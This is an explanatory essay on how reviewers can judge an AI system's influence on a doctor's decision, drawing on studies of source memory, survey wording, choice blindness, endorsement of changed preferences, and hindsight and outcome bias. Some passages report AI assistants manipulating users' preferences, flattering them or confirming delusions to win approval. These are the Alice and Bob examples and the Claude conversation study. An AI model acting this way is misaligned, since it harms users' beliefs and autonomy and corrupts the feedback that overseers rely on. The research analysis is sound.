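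In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested how well people remember which parts of their work came from a chatbot. For each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the ocean, 184 participants came up with five ideas of one to three words and later wrote a sentence about each idea. They did each step either alone or with a chatbot, giving four workflows. A week later, the researchers showed them 40 sentences from their earlier work and 20 decoys. Participants said whether they had worked on each sentence and, if so, whether the idea and the sentence had come from them or from the AI.

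| Idea | Sentence | Odds of naming the idea's source correctly | Odds of naming the sentence's source correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Alone | Baseline | Baseline |
| With AI | Alone | 95% lower | 65% lower |
| Alone | With AI | 86% lower | 63% lower |
| With AI | With AI | Losses partly offset | Losses partly offset, but below baseline |

The odds of being right are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a 95% fall in the odds is not a 95% fall in accuracy. Suppose people who did everything alone were right about their ideas 95% of the time, or odds of 19 to 1. Cutting those odds by 95%, as in one of the mixed workflows, leaves 0.95 to 1, or an accuracy of about 49%, which is no better than tossing a coin. Cutting them by 86% leaves 2.66 to 1, or about 73%.

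Participants could only answer that an idea was their own or that it came from the AI, so their errors went in both directions. They sometimes said the chatbot's idea was their own when they had written the sentence themselves, or credited the chatbot with their own idea when it had written the sentence. These errors would be expected if people keep a general impression of whether the AI was involved and apply it to both the idea and the writing. That would also explain why people who had used the AI for both steps did better than those who had used it for only one.

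The experiment counts an idea as the AI's if the participant had the chatbot available when producing it. Someone who thought of an idea alone and then turned to the chatbot would be marked wrong for claiming it as their own. Some of the errors may be correct memories of who did what, so the true loss of source memory may be smaller than the odds suggest.

Participants also overestimated their own accuracy, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. They were less confident about work that involved the AI, so their confidence was somewhat informative, but not enough to make up for the errors.

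Mixed workflows are common. If the doctor reaches a diagnosis herself and lets an AI system write the note, she might tell a reviewer that the AI suggested the diagnosis. If she takes a suggested diagnosis from the system and writes it up in her own words, she might say that she thought of it. Zindulka and colleagues point out that months after lawyers submit a filing, courts may ask them which parts an AI wrote, a much longer delay than the week in the experiment.

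Even a correct answer wouldn't show how much the AI mattered. The doctor might accurately remember that the AI mentioned a brain bleed first, although she would have thought of it herself ten seconds later.

### How the wording of the question changes the answer

To find out how an event affected public opinion, pollsters often ask people directly. In 2017, after several women accused Roy Moore, a Senate candidate in Alabama, of sexual misconduct toward them when they were underage, a polling firm asked 575 voters whether the allegations made them more or less likely to support him. Some commentators were appalled that 29% said more likely. In *Asking About Attitude Change*, Graham and Coppock (2021) think these voters meant that they supported Moore anyway.

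Pollsters like those in Alabama ask respondents how something changed their view. Graham and Coppock argue that people often answer this "change question" by saying what their view is, which survey researchers call response substitution. They tested this by letting some respondents state their opinion first. Reports of having changed fell by about 10 percentage points, as one would expect from response substitution.

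The alternative is a counterfactual question, which asks what the respondent's view would have been without the information. The respondent first gives their present view and then imagines not having had the information. The researcher does the subtraction:

reported influence = present view − imagined view without the information

A change question requires the person to work out both views and compare them at once, and it records only the direction of the difference. The counterfactual version splits this work into steps. It also asks for the comparison that defines influence, although the person can only guess what their view would have been without the AI.

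Graham and Coppock checked both kinds of question against experiments that randomly assigned who received the information. One concerned Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota whom a Democratic colleague had accused of sexual harassment. Few respondents would have heard of him. The experiment and the counterfactual questions measured support on a seven-point scale, so negative numbers in the table mean lost support.

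| Respondents | Most common answer to the change question | Effect in the experiment | Effect according to counterfactual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Less likely to support him (87%) | 0.02 | −0.49 |
| Republicans | No change (57%) | −2.01 | −1.07 |

Answers to the change question wrongly suggested that the accusation had moved Democrats more than Republicans. Democrats said it had put them off Cornish, but they probably had little support for him to lose. Republicans mostly said it made no difference, though it lowered their support for him by two points on average. Answers to the counterfactual questions correctly showed that Republicans had moved more, but they overstated the effect on Democrats and captured only about half of the effect on Republicans. Only 53 Democrats and 37 Republicans answered the change question in this form.

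Across ten pieces of information and two parties, the change question gave the wrong direction in 12 of 20 comparisons and the counterfactual questions did so in 3. A later correction, *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021), Public Opinion Quarterly 85(1)*, keeps those counts but corrects the original article's claim that neither the reported effect nor the real one was distinguishable from zero in each of the three counterfactual failures. This is true of only two. In the third, Democrats asked about Cornish reported a clear loss of support that the experiment didn't find.

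Even with better wording, the estimates differed significantly from the experimental results in 6 of the 20 comparisons. Graham and Coppock therefore treat the answers as people's beliefs about what influenced them, and don't claim to measure the influence itself.

### A verdict in the middle of a survey

A harder test came in 2024, when a New York jury convicted Donald Trump of falsifying business records. Political scientists were surveying the same group of about 6,000 Americans on the presidential election in eight waves, roughly a month apart. The verdict came during one wave, after 38% of respondents had answered and before the other 62% did. The researchers could compare the two groups and see what each person had said in earlier months.

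Among people who had backed Trump in the previous wave, the verdict had almost no effect. Support was 1.5 percentage points higher among those who answered after it, a difference that could easily be chance. But when the researchers asked a change question, 60.5% of his earlier supporters said the verdict had made them much more likely to vote for him. Taken at face value and combined with how these people then voted in the survey, their answers imply a gain of about 6 points.

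Before the verdict, the researchers had also asked people how they would vote if the jury found Trump guilty and if it didn't. About 10% of his supporters said they would vote for him only if he was found not guilty. The answers to these counterfactual questions implied a loss of 8 to 10 points. The answers to the change question implied a gain, and both sets of answers greatly overstated the effect of the verdict.

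Shortly before the verdict, about two-thirds of those 10% still said they would vote for Trump. If they had predicted their own behavior correctly, that share would have fallen to zero after the jury convicted him, but it barely changed. Their support had also been less steady in earlier waves, so their answers seem to have reflected how weakly they supported him. Even the counterfactual questions had measured the strength of people's support, which then looked like an effect of the verdict.

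The comparison is imperfect because the counterfactual questions contrast a guilty verdict with an acquittal, while the survey contrasts a guilty verdict with not yet knowing the result. People who already expected a conviction might have taken it into account and had no reason to move, but the researchers found no drop in support among those who hadn't expected one either. A more important difference for reviewers is that these people were predicting a reaction to something that hadn't happened, while the doctor would be imagining the absence of something that had, as in most uses of the counterfactual question after an event. She knows how she reacted to the AI's estimate but has to imagine what she would have thought without it.

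### Why people overstate some influences and miss others

Voters said a verdict had changed them when it hadn't, while people who had used an AI mostly denied its real influence on them. Question wording explains part of this difference, since asking people whether something changed them invites them to take sides. But it can't explain all of it, because Krügel and colleagues asked a counterfactual question and their participants still underestimated ChatGPT's influence.

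Nisbett and Wilson's account, that people explain their judgments by looking for a plausible cause, fits both errors. A criminal conviction is an obvious reason to think differently about a candidate, so people cite it whether or not it had any effect. They overlook a few gray words on a screen because those don't seem like a reason to change one's mind about the death penalty. The account also fits the stock-ranking experiment, in which people whom the AI moved more did report more influence, because an AI that argues for a particular ranking is a plausible cause of a new ranking.

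People may also answer the question they wish the reviewer had asked. A Trump supporter who says the verdict made him more likely to vote for Trump is expressing loyalty. A professional who says the AI made no difference may be saying she thinks for herself. Both would be examples of response substitution, though none of these studies tested whether it explains what people say about AI.

If so, whether people understate or overstate the AI's influence could depend on what is at stake for them. None of the participants in the AI experiments faced blame for their decisions. A doctor whose patient has come to harm may be accused of deferring to a machine, which gives her a reason to understate its influence. If the hospital had told her to follow the system, she would have a reason to overstate it. A reviewer who has read that people underestimate AI's influence and adjusts every answer upward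 will make some answers less accurate.

The doctor in our example ended at 60%, and without the AI she would have reached 40%, so its influence was 20 points. If the reviewer asks whether the AI changed her mind, she might say "not really", which gives the reviewer no figure. It would be better to ask first what she now thinks the chance of a bleed was on the evidence she had, and then what she would have thought without the AI's estimate. If she says 60% and 55%, she is reporting an influence of 5 points. If she feels that the system misled her, she might say 60% and 30%, an influence of 30 points. The reviewer can compare her figure with other evidence, but shouldn't report it as the AI's effect.

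Ericsson and Simon's work suggests asking about things she would have attended to. She may remember whether she reopened the scan after seeing the AI's reading, which area she looked at and whether she saw anything new there. Her answers won't measure how much the AI influenced her, and her memory of these details will fade. But they require less inference than explaining her decision would, and some of them can be checked. If she says she reopened the scan and the imaging software shows she didn't, the reviewer learns that her account is wrong on that point, which a question about influence would not have revealed.

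## Approving of the new view afterwards

A reviewer who can't tell how much the AI changed the doctor's mind could ask her whether she approves of the change. If she has thought it over and is glad she raised her estimate, a hospital seems to have little basis for calling the AI's influence improper. Under this endorsement test, influence on someone's views is legitimate if that person approves of the result on reflection.

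### Why the person's approval seems decisive

The test leaves the judgment to the person whose mind changed. A reviewer who overrules her must claim to know better than she does what she should think or want, which respect for autonomy is supposed to rule out. The test also allows for learning. A student may dread a statistics course and later be glad she took it, and she can't know what it has to teach until she has taken it. If her initial wishes were decisive, much ordinary education would count as manipulation. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes the intuition behind such retrospective judgments, which is that people generally refine what they want over time, so their latest evaluation should be their best.

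A serious version of the test requires more than contentment. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, ask whether the person, looking back over everything that happened, would prefer that some readily available change had been made. The doctor might be happy with her 60% and still wish the system had pointed to the suspicious area before giving her a figure.

Asking a person afterwards whether she approves of her new view is a flawed test, because she answers with the mind the AI has changed. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's developers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, and during training it learned that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice goes on eating badly, stops feeling guilty and ends up truly satisfied.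 She passes the test, although she would have been horrified at the outset.

This problem affects the doctor's estimate less than Alice's diet, because a hospital can count how many patients with similar scans turn out to have a bleed. But the doctor's decision also depends on her threshold for transferring patients, which reflects how she weighs a missed bleed against a needless transfer. If the AI had persuaded her to raise that threshold from 50% to 70%, and she now approved of the change, counting bleeds would not show which threshold was right.

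### Defending an answer one never gave

Experiments on choice blindness show that the reasons a person gives for a view can have little to do with how she came to hold it. In the original experiment, which Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published in 2005, participants looked at two photographs of faces and chose the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the rejected photograph instead. Participants reported only 13% of these swaps at the time. In most other cases, they explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected.

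Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested whether such a swap could change political views for longer than a few minutes, in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. Their participants, recruited at a Swedish university, worked through the following steps:

1. On a tablet, they read 12 statements about current policy, such as returning schools to state control, and marked their agreement on a line from 0 to 100.
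2. The experimenter came back and went over four of the answers with them. The tablet had secretly moved two of the marks to the opposite side of the line.
3. Participants read out each statement and said where they stood. Half of them also explained why. Anyone who thought a mark was wrong could press a button and change it.
4. A few minutes later they rated the same statements on paper, and they did so again about a week later. Only then did the researchers reveal the swaps.

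The first experiment had 140 participants and the second had 232. In both, participants let about half of the altered answers stand. The table gives the share of later ratings that fell on the opposite side of the line from the participant's original answer.

| | A few minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, altered answers that participants accepted | 73% | 41% |
| Experiment 1, answers the tablet left alone | 11% | 12% |
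| Experiment 2, altered answers that participants accepted | 67% | 47% |
| Experiment 2, answers the tablet left alone | 13% | 17% |

The comparison exaggerates the effect somewhat. People accepted more swaps on issues where they had been less confident, and they might have wavered on those issues anyway. Chance decided which answers the tablet altered, so a fairer comparison includes all the altered answers, even those that participants corrected. In that comparison, the swaps moved views by 12 to 13 points out of 100 after a few minutes and by roughly 5 to 7 points after a week, although nobody had argued for the change. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports a similar test with faces, in which the swaps changed people's preferences only briefly. According to Strandberg and colleagues, the effect had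 gone within a week. People may have had fewer arguments to remember when judging faces.

Among participants who accepted a swap, those who had explained "their" answer moved about 10 points further than those who had only read it out. The explanations may have persuaded the people who gave them. But participants who had to explain themselves also corrected slightly more of the swaps, so those who still accepted one may have been easier to sway. If explaining an answer does persuade people, a reviewer who asks the doctor to justify her 60% before asking whether she approves of it may be raising her approval.

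Strandberg and colleagues didn't ask participants whether they endorsed their new views, but a participant who had given her own reasons for a position and still held it a week later would probably have said yes. Her approval would have been sincere, but a reviewer couldn't have learned from it where the position came from.

### Do people really miss the swap?

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the procedure on a task that AI developers pay people to do. Fifty online workers each picked the better of two chatbot answers in 20 trials. On half of the trials, the next page showed the chosen answer and asked for a justification. Four times per worker, that page showed the rejected answer, labeled as the worker's choice. The workers objected to 18 of the 200 swaps and missed or ignored the other 91%.

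The justifications are less striking than the headline figure. In 21% of the swaps, workers gave reasons that fitted only the answer they had rejected. One had preferred an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it described Lucifer as a planet. In another 34.5%, the reasons fitted the answer the worker had chosen, which suggests that these workers remembered their choice and hardly read the page. In a further 35.5%, the reasons were too vague to match to either answer, such as "Good response. I like it".

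Fifty people is a small sample, and language models first sorted the justifications, though Wu then had the results checked by hand. The workers probably didn't feel strongly about many of the pairs, since they agreed with the preferences already recorded only 56% of the time, little better than chance. A doctor who had committed to a diagnosis would presumably notice a swap more often.

Researchers also disagree about whether people who don't mention a swap have failed to notice it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise, as they chose between photographs. In two experiments with 64 participants in all, pupils widened after a swap whether or not the participant mentioned it, and participants later admitted to having noticed swaps they hadn't reported. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people often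 detect the swap but hesitate to say so, perhaps because they suspect they pressed the wrong key or don't want to accuse the experimenter. Some of their comparisons rest on very few people. In the first experiment, only 11 participants had unreported swaps that the researchers could analyze. Pupils may also widen when a person registers something but couldn't have said what it was.

Wu argues that the dispute makes no difference to AI developers, because a worker who notices the swap and keeps quiet leaves the same wrong label. It matters more to a reviewer, because someone who silently notices and plays along hasn't changed her mind and is only being polite when she explains the choice. Silent awareness probably accounts for part of Wu's 91%, given how many justifications matched the original choice. It is a weaker explanation of the political experiments, where participants had a button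 for correcting mistakes and the experimenter reminded them of it if they hesitated. Participants who knew that the tablet was wrong would have had little reason to repeat its answer on paper a week later, except perhaps to stay consistent with what they had said aloud.

### Approval from people who use a chatbot

In these experiments the researchers arranged the influence. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of it in 1.5 million ordinary conversations that people had with the chatbot Claude during one week of December 2025. Several of their questions concern approval. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

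They call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments don't reflect her own values, or her actions conflict with those values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so they mostly measured potential, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could have these effects. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as most requests for help with code. A second rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each effect. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

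The researchers then took a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. They compared the share of thumbs up in two groups of conversations with the share across the whole sample. One group had moderate or severe potential for the harm. The other showed signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. The table combines these results with the rates of severe potential from Anthropic's summary of the research.

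| Kind of potential | What a severe case looks like | How common severe cases were | Approval where there was potential | Approval where it seemed to have happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Distorted value judgments | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the AI | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
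| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

Users thus tended to like conversations that could mislead them. At first sight, the last column suggests that they stopped liking them once they had acted on them, except when they had come to believe something false. That exception is the worst result for the endorsement test, because these users approved as a result of the false belief. People who had adopted conspiracy theories with Claude's encouragement canceled subscriptions and ended relationships, and most still believed the theories afterwards.

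The lower approval in the other two rows is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers often identified a distorted action by the user's regret, so conversations in that group were bound to get worse ratings. They also compared different conversations rather than following the same people over time, and a user who came to regret a conversation a month later would seldom have gone back to change the rating. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

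Regret also depends on how things turned out. Many of the unhappy users had sent a message that Claude drafted to a partner, an ex or a relative. Some complained that "it wasn't me", but often the recipient had also rejected or blocked them. If the same message had brought a warm reply, some of these users might have been delighted with it. The same outcome bias can affect the doctor. If her patient comes to harm, she may repudiate an influence she would have welcomed had the patient done well, so a reviewer can't treat her regret as proof that the influence was improper, or her approval as proof that it was fine.

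### Whose preferences count when an AI can change them

Carroll and colleagues state the problem mathematically. Engineers usually describe what a person wants with a reward function, which scores each action an AI might take, and they assume that this function stays fixed. Carroll and colleagues let the function change, including in response to the AI's own actions. Someone then has to decide which version of the function to use when scoring those actions.

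Their simplest example has two states. Bob is an ordinary user, and an AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist. Ordinary Bob scores a day of conspiracy theories at −100, while Bob the conspiracy theorist scores it at +100. Suppose for simplicity that both score a day without them at 0, and that the system shows him conspiracy theories for three days.

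| Whose scores count | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 | −100 | −100 | −300 |
| Bob as he is on each day | −100 | +100 | +100 | +100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +100 | +100 | +100 | +300 |

Doing nothing totals 0 in every row, so the system should leave Bob alone under the first method and convert him under the other two. The endorsement test, in the last row, gives influence the most favorable score of the three, even after a single day, when Bob's day-by-day total would still be −100. Carroll and colleagues call this kind of scoring a "carte blanche" for influence because it ignores everything Bob thought before the AI changed him.

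The scores don't establish that the first row is the right one either. Suppose the system gets Bob to exercise, which he hates at first and loves once he is fit. The scores could be identical, but most people would side with the later Bob. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story in this way can reverse our intuitions without changing the mathematics. The two cases differ in how the change came about and whether it left Bob with false beliefs. Kanwal and Tran therefore treat endorsement as one requirement among several. They would also limit how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, compared with what would have happened otherwise, and forbid it from making the factual beliefs behind those preferences less accurate. Conspiracy theories would fail that last requirement even if Bob enjoyed them.

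The choice of row matters to AI developers because they commonly train chatbots on the preferences people express after reading the answers. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the last row and argue that it can reward flattery or sounding authoritative if these win the reader over. Sharma and colleagues tested one model that Anthropic had trained to predict such preferences, using prompts written to invite disempowering answers. The model didn't favor those answers much, but it didn't discourage them either.

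### Asking for approval in advance

If a person's judgment is compromised after her mind has been changed, a reviewer could rely on her earlier judgment. The doctor might have said before her shift whether she wanted the AI to change her mind. Her answer would at least be free of the influence in question, and it would have protected both Alice and ordinary Bob.

Relying on a person's approval in advance fails when their initial preferences are bad. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first asks him, a system that follows his initial preferences will keep him one. Carroll and colleagues also describe Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and at first endorses his unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that followed his initial preferences would encourage those patterns, even though he would have come to question them.

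Carroll and colleagues propose combining the two views by accepting an AI's influence only if every version of the person would prefer it to having no AI. This criterion is safe but very restrictive. Only doing nothing meets it in Bob's case, and Kanwal and Tran object that it would often lead to inaction in real situations too. It can still help a reviewer somewhat. If the doctor wrote down beforehand that she wanted to hear the AI's estimate whenever it differed sharply from hers, and she is still glad she heard it, there is little left to dispute about her consent. If her earlier and later views conflict, her later approval can't settle whether the influence was acceptable.

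She would do better to approve a method than a conclusion. She can sensibly agree to let the system mark areas of a scan and give a probability, but she can't say in advance whether she wants to end up at 60% on a scan she hasn't seen.

### Disclosing how the influence worked

Another option is to tell her how the AI affected her and then ask whether she still approves. If it drew her attention to a bright patch, knowing this doesn't weaken her reasons, because she can look at the patch again. But if the 80% estimate came from mistaking a surgical clip for blood, or if she changed her mind mainly because of alarming wording, she may well withdraw her approval. It is hard to defend an influence by pointing to her consent if the influence depends on her not knowing about it.

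Telling the doctor how she was influenced and asking whether she approves is better than asking whether she is happy with her new estimate, but it has limits. In the autocomplete experiments, telling people afterwards that the assistant was biased didn't undo the shift in their opinions. The doctor might likewise condemn the method but keep her new estimate, partly because she has since found her own reasons for it. The reviewer also has to know how the influence worked before he can disclose it, and he may only have a guess.

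### Comparing the change with informed discussion

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) takes a third approach, comparing how chatbots change people's views with how discussion among well-informed citizens changes them, rather than asking the person whose view changed. Its standard is the deliberative poll, in which organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them talk in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. Hewitt and colleagues argue that participants change their minds mainly because they recognize reasons they endorse. People with opposed politics might therefore accept the process as fair without agreeing on where it should lead.

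The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls, on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and the behavior of chatbots. They then had 4,088 people each talk with one of six AI models. Three-quarters discussed one of the polls' topics, and the rest talked about travel. The proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support in the conversations about them, but the people who talked about travel showed no sign of this pattern.

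The resemblance was incomplete, because deliberation had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans and talking with a chatbot didn't. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell people what they want to hear more than political opponents do, though they didn't test this. They also warn that a chatbot could move opinion in the same direction as deliberation but by different means. Or it could move opinion in the opposite direction for good reasons, for example by supplying a fact that the poll's briefing materials left out.

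In the same study, participants found some models much more accurate, compelling and enjoyable than others, with DeepSeek V3.1 scoring well and GPT-5 poorly on most of these measures. Yet the models hardly differed in how they changed people's views, so how much someone liked a conversation was a poor guide to its effect on her opinions.

A hospital could apply the idea by having small groups of doctors discuss a set of scans without the AI, then checking whether the AI shifts individual doctors' estimates in the same direction as discussion does. If the AI often shifts them the other way, the hospital should find out why, even if every doctor who uses it is satisfied. But the comparison would show only the AI's usual effect, not whether this doctor had good reason to move from 30% to 60% on this scan.

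## Judging a decision by how it turned out

Suppose the doctor had written everything down, so that nobody needed to rely on her memory or on her opinion of the AI. A reviewer would still have to decide whether she could have known better, while knowing himself whether the patient had a bleed. That knowledge can distort his view of what was foreseeable (hindsight bias) and his rating of her decision (outcome bias). Both biases appear in experiments where participants have no stake in the case, so even an impartial reviewer is prone to them.

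### Guessing what someone else could have foreseen

The standard demonstration of hindsight bias comes from Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975). Students in Israel read short accounts of events they were unlikely to know about, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each account came with four possible outcomes. One group of students learned nothing about how the war ended. Four other groups each read an extra sentence presenting a different outcome as the real one, so most of these students got a false ending. All the students then used the facts in the account to estimate how likely each outcome had been.

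In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons, an outcome seemed more likely to students who thought it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. This can be reasonable, since someone who hears that the Gurkhas won has learned something about how well they fought. Fischhoff ran two more experiments where this defense doesn't apply. In one, students had to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, but the average difference was still 9.2 points. In the other, 94 students guessed what students at other universities had answered without knowing the ending. Their guesses were 8.7 points higher, on average, for an outcome they believed had happened.

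Much like these 94 students, a reviewer has to work out how a case looked to someone who didn't know the result. Students who believed the Gurkhas had won guessed that other people would have given the Gurkhas a 43% chance of winning, while students who hadn't read an ending guessed 25%. The first group thought others would have seen more signs of a Gurkha victory, even though the British had actually won.

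Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed important. The account of the war mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after some sharp defeats. Students who thought the British had won rated this fact's importance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. A reviewer who knows that the patient had a bleed may pick out a bright patch on the scan, or a caution in the AI's output, and wonder how the doctor could have given it so little weight. Students who knew an ending also gave more reasons for their guesses than students who didn't, so the reviewer may find his view easy to defend.

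Hindsight bias can also distort a reviewer's estimate of the AI's influence. The doctor ended at 60% and would have reached 40% on her own, so the AI moved her by 20 points. If knowing there was a bleed raises the reviewer's estimate of that unaided figure by 9 points, he will say 49% and put the AI's influence at 11 points. If knowing there was no bleed lowers his estimate by 9 points, he will say 31% and put the influence at 29 points. The AI's influence then seems more than twice as large when it misled her as when it helped her, although it was the same in both cases. The 9 points come from students' judgments about a colonial war, so the true distortion could be much smaller or larger.

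### How strong hindsight bias is

Two teams have averaged the results of many experiments. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it more likely, which they called small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average effect (d) of 0.39. This d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much answers vary within a group. The two results nearly agree, because a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a d of about 0.35 if the groups are of equal size. A d of 0.39 means the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of the people who don't.

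The average may overstate the effect on a hospital reviewer. Guilbault and colleagues found stronger effects for general-knowledge questions than for real events and case histories, and for neutral outcomes than for good or bad ones. A review of a missed bleed involves a case history with a bad outcome. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham estimated that the bias might lead at most 7% to 27% of people to decide differently, depending on the task and the outcome, and possibly none. Presumably most of these people would already have been close to deciding the other way, so the bias matters most when a case is finely balanced.

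Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in which participants tried to answer as if they didn't know the outcome. With 890 participants, they found an average d of 0.60, well above the averages across studies. In *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) repeated the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between those who knew the outcome and those who didn't. An exploratory analysis of all their comparisons pooled together gave a d of only 0.12. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a replication database entry, also lists a failed attempt by Pinto in 2024. Its title and result are so close to those of Seda and colleagues that it may describe the same participants.

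It isn't clear why the Brazilian study found so little. A successful replication with twice as many people and scores of earlier experiments still support hindsight bias, but this one failure is a good reason not to assume that every reviewer is off by some fixed amount. None of these replications repeated the experiment in which students guessed other people's estimates, so the evidence closest to a reviewer's task is less well tested. Reviewers can't avoid the bias just by deciding to be careful. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff concludes that warning people about it has no discernible effect.

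### Rating the decision itself

A reviewer could correctly judge how likely a bleed was and still think worse of the doctor because the patient died. Baron and Hershey (1988) tested for this second bias in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*. They told people the odds, so that the result couldn't change their view of how risky the decision had been.

In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). One decision concerned a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. When his physician went ahead and the operation succeeded, students rated the decision at 0.85 on average. When the man died, the same students rated it at −0.05. Baron and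 Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should count, and seven said it shouldn't, though those seven had rated decisions more highly when they turned out well.

The students may have suspected that the physician knew more than they did. Baron and Hershey therefore also used bets on a fair roulette wheel, where the person choosing could have no extra information. In one, a man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his choice at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. What would have happened if he had chosen differently also affected their ratings. When he took the $200, they rated the choice at 15.1 if the bet would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Reviewers of AI-influenced decisions often have this kind of information, because they can see from a log that the doctor would have been right if she had followed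 the system.

Another experiment tested whether people would trust a lucky person with their own money. Students imagined a classmate drawing cards for both of them, with each red card paying them $20 apiece. The classmate drew first from a deck with an unknown mix of colors and then from an ordinary deck. Drawing a red card from the unknown deck is a small reason to draw from it again, so switching decks was slightly unwise after a win but sensible after a loss. Yet among students whose classmate won both times, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose again and one became less so. Among those whose classmate lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 less. A hospital could make the same mistake when it decides whether to keep using an AI system after a few striking results.

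Baron and Hershey's samples were small, but their main finding has held up in a much larger study. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the bypass case with 692 people online in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023). Each person read about only one outcome, as a reviewer would, and had to state the 8% death rate correctly before rating the decision. In some versions the patient made the decision instead of the physician.

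| Who decided to operate | Average rating if the operation succeeded | Average rating if it failed | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

These effects are two to three times the average for hindsight bias, although a single vivid case may exaggerate them. People judged the physician more harshly than the patient after a failure but not after a success, so outcome bias may harm professionals more than people who decide for themselves. Outcome bias lowered people's opinion of the decision, but most did not condemn it, and the average rating stayed on the favorable side of the scale even after a failure.

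Only 44 participants thought they should ignore the outcome. They also showed the bias (d = 0.64), though with so few people the true figure could be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08. The others mostly thought the outcome should count, rating that idea above 4 out of 5 on average. Participants answered this question after rating the decision, so some may have been justifying their ratings. But if jurors sincerely believe that a patient's death is relevant to whether the doctor decided well, telling them to be objective won't change much, because they will think they already are.

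Participants who read about a success were also slightly more inclined to think most people would have chosen the operation. This could matter in a malpractice case, where the court compares the doctor with other competent doctors. A reviewer who knows that the operation failed may imagine, without asking any other doctors, that they would have acted differently.

The two biases can operate separately. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, surveyed people in Britain and Germany about two weeks after the 2012 Games. People who thought the Games had gone well tended to think better of the 2005 decision to hold them in London, as did people who thought a success had been foreseeable. Neither link explained the other. Some respondents may have liked London, which would have raised all their ratings. Still, the survey suggests that a reviewer who corrects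 his estimate of what the doctor could have foreseen may still blame her for the result.

### When a result is good evidence

It would be odd to ignore results altogether. Good decisions succeed more often than bad ones, so a failure is some evidence that the decision was bad. Suppose good decisions succeed 80% of the time and bad ones 50%, and a reviewer who knows nothing else thinks each equally likely. After a failure, Bayes' rule gives

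chance the decision was good = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.10 / 0.35 ≈ 29%

The reviewer is right to lower his opinion from 50% to 29%. Baron and Hershey accept this kind of reasoning, because a reviewer with no better source can use the result to infer something about what the decider knew. But it doesn't justify the judgments of the participants in their experiments, who already had all the relevant information.

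How far the reviewer should lower his opinion of the decision depends on what he already knew. In the table, the success rates stay the same and only his confidence in the decision before he learned the result varies.

| Chance the decision was good, before the result | After a failure | After a success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29% | 62% |
| 90% | 78% | 94% |
| 95% | 88% | 97% |
| 99% | 98% | 99% |

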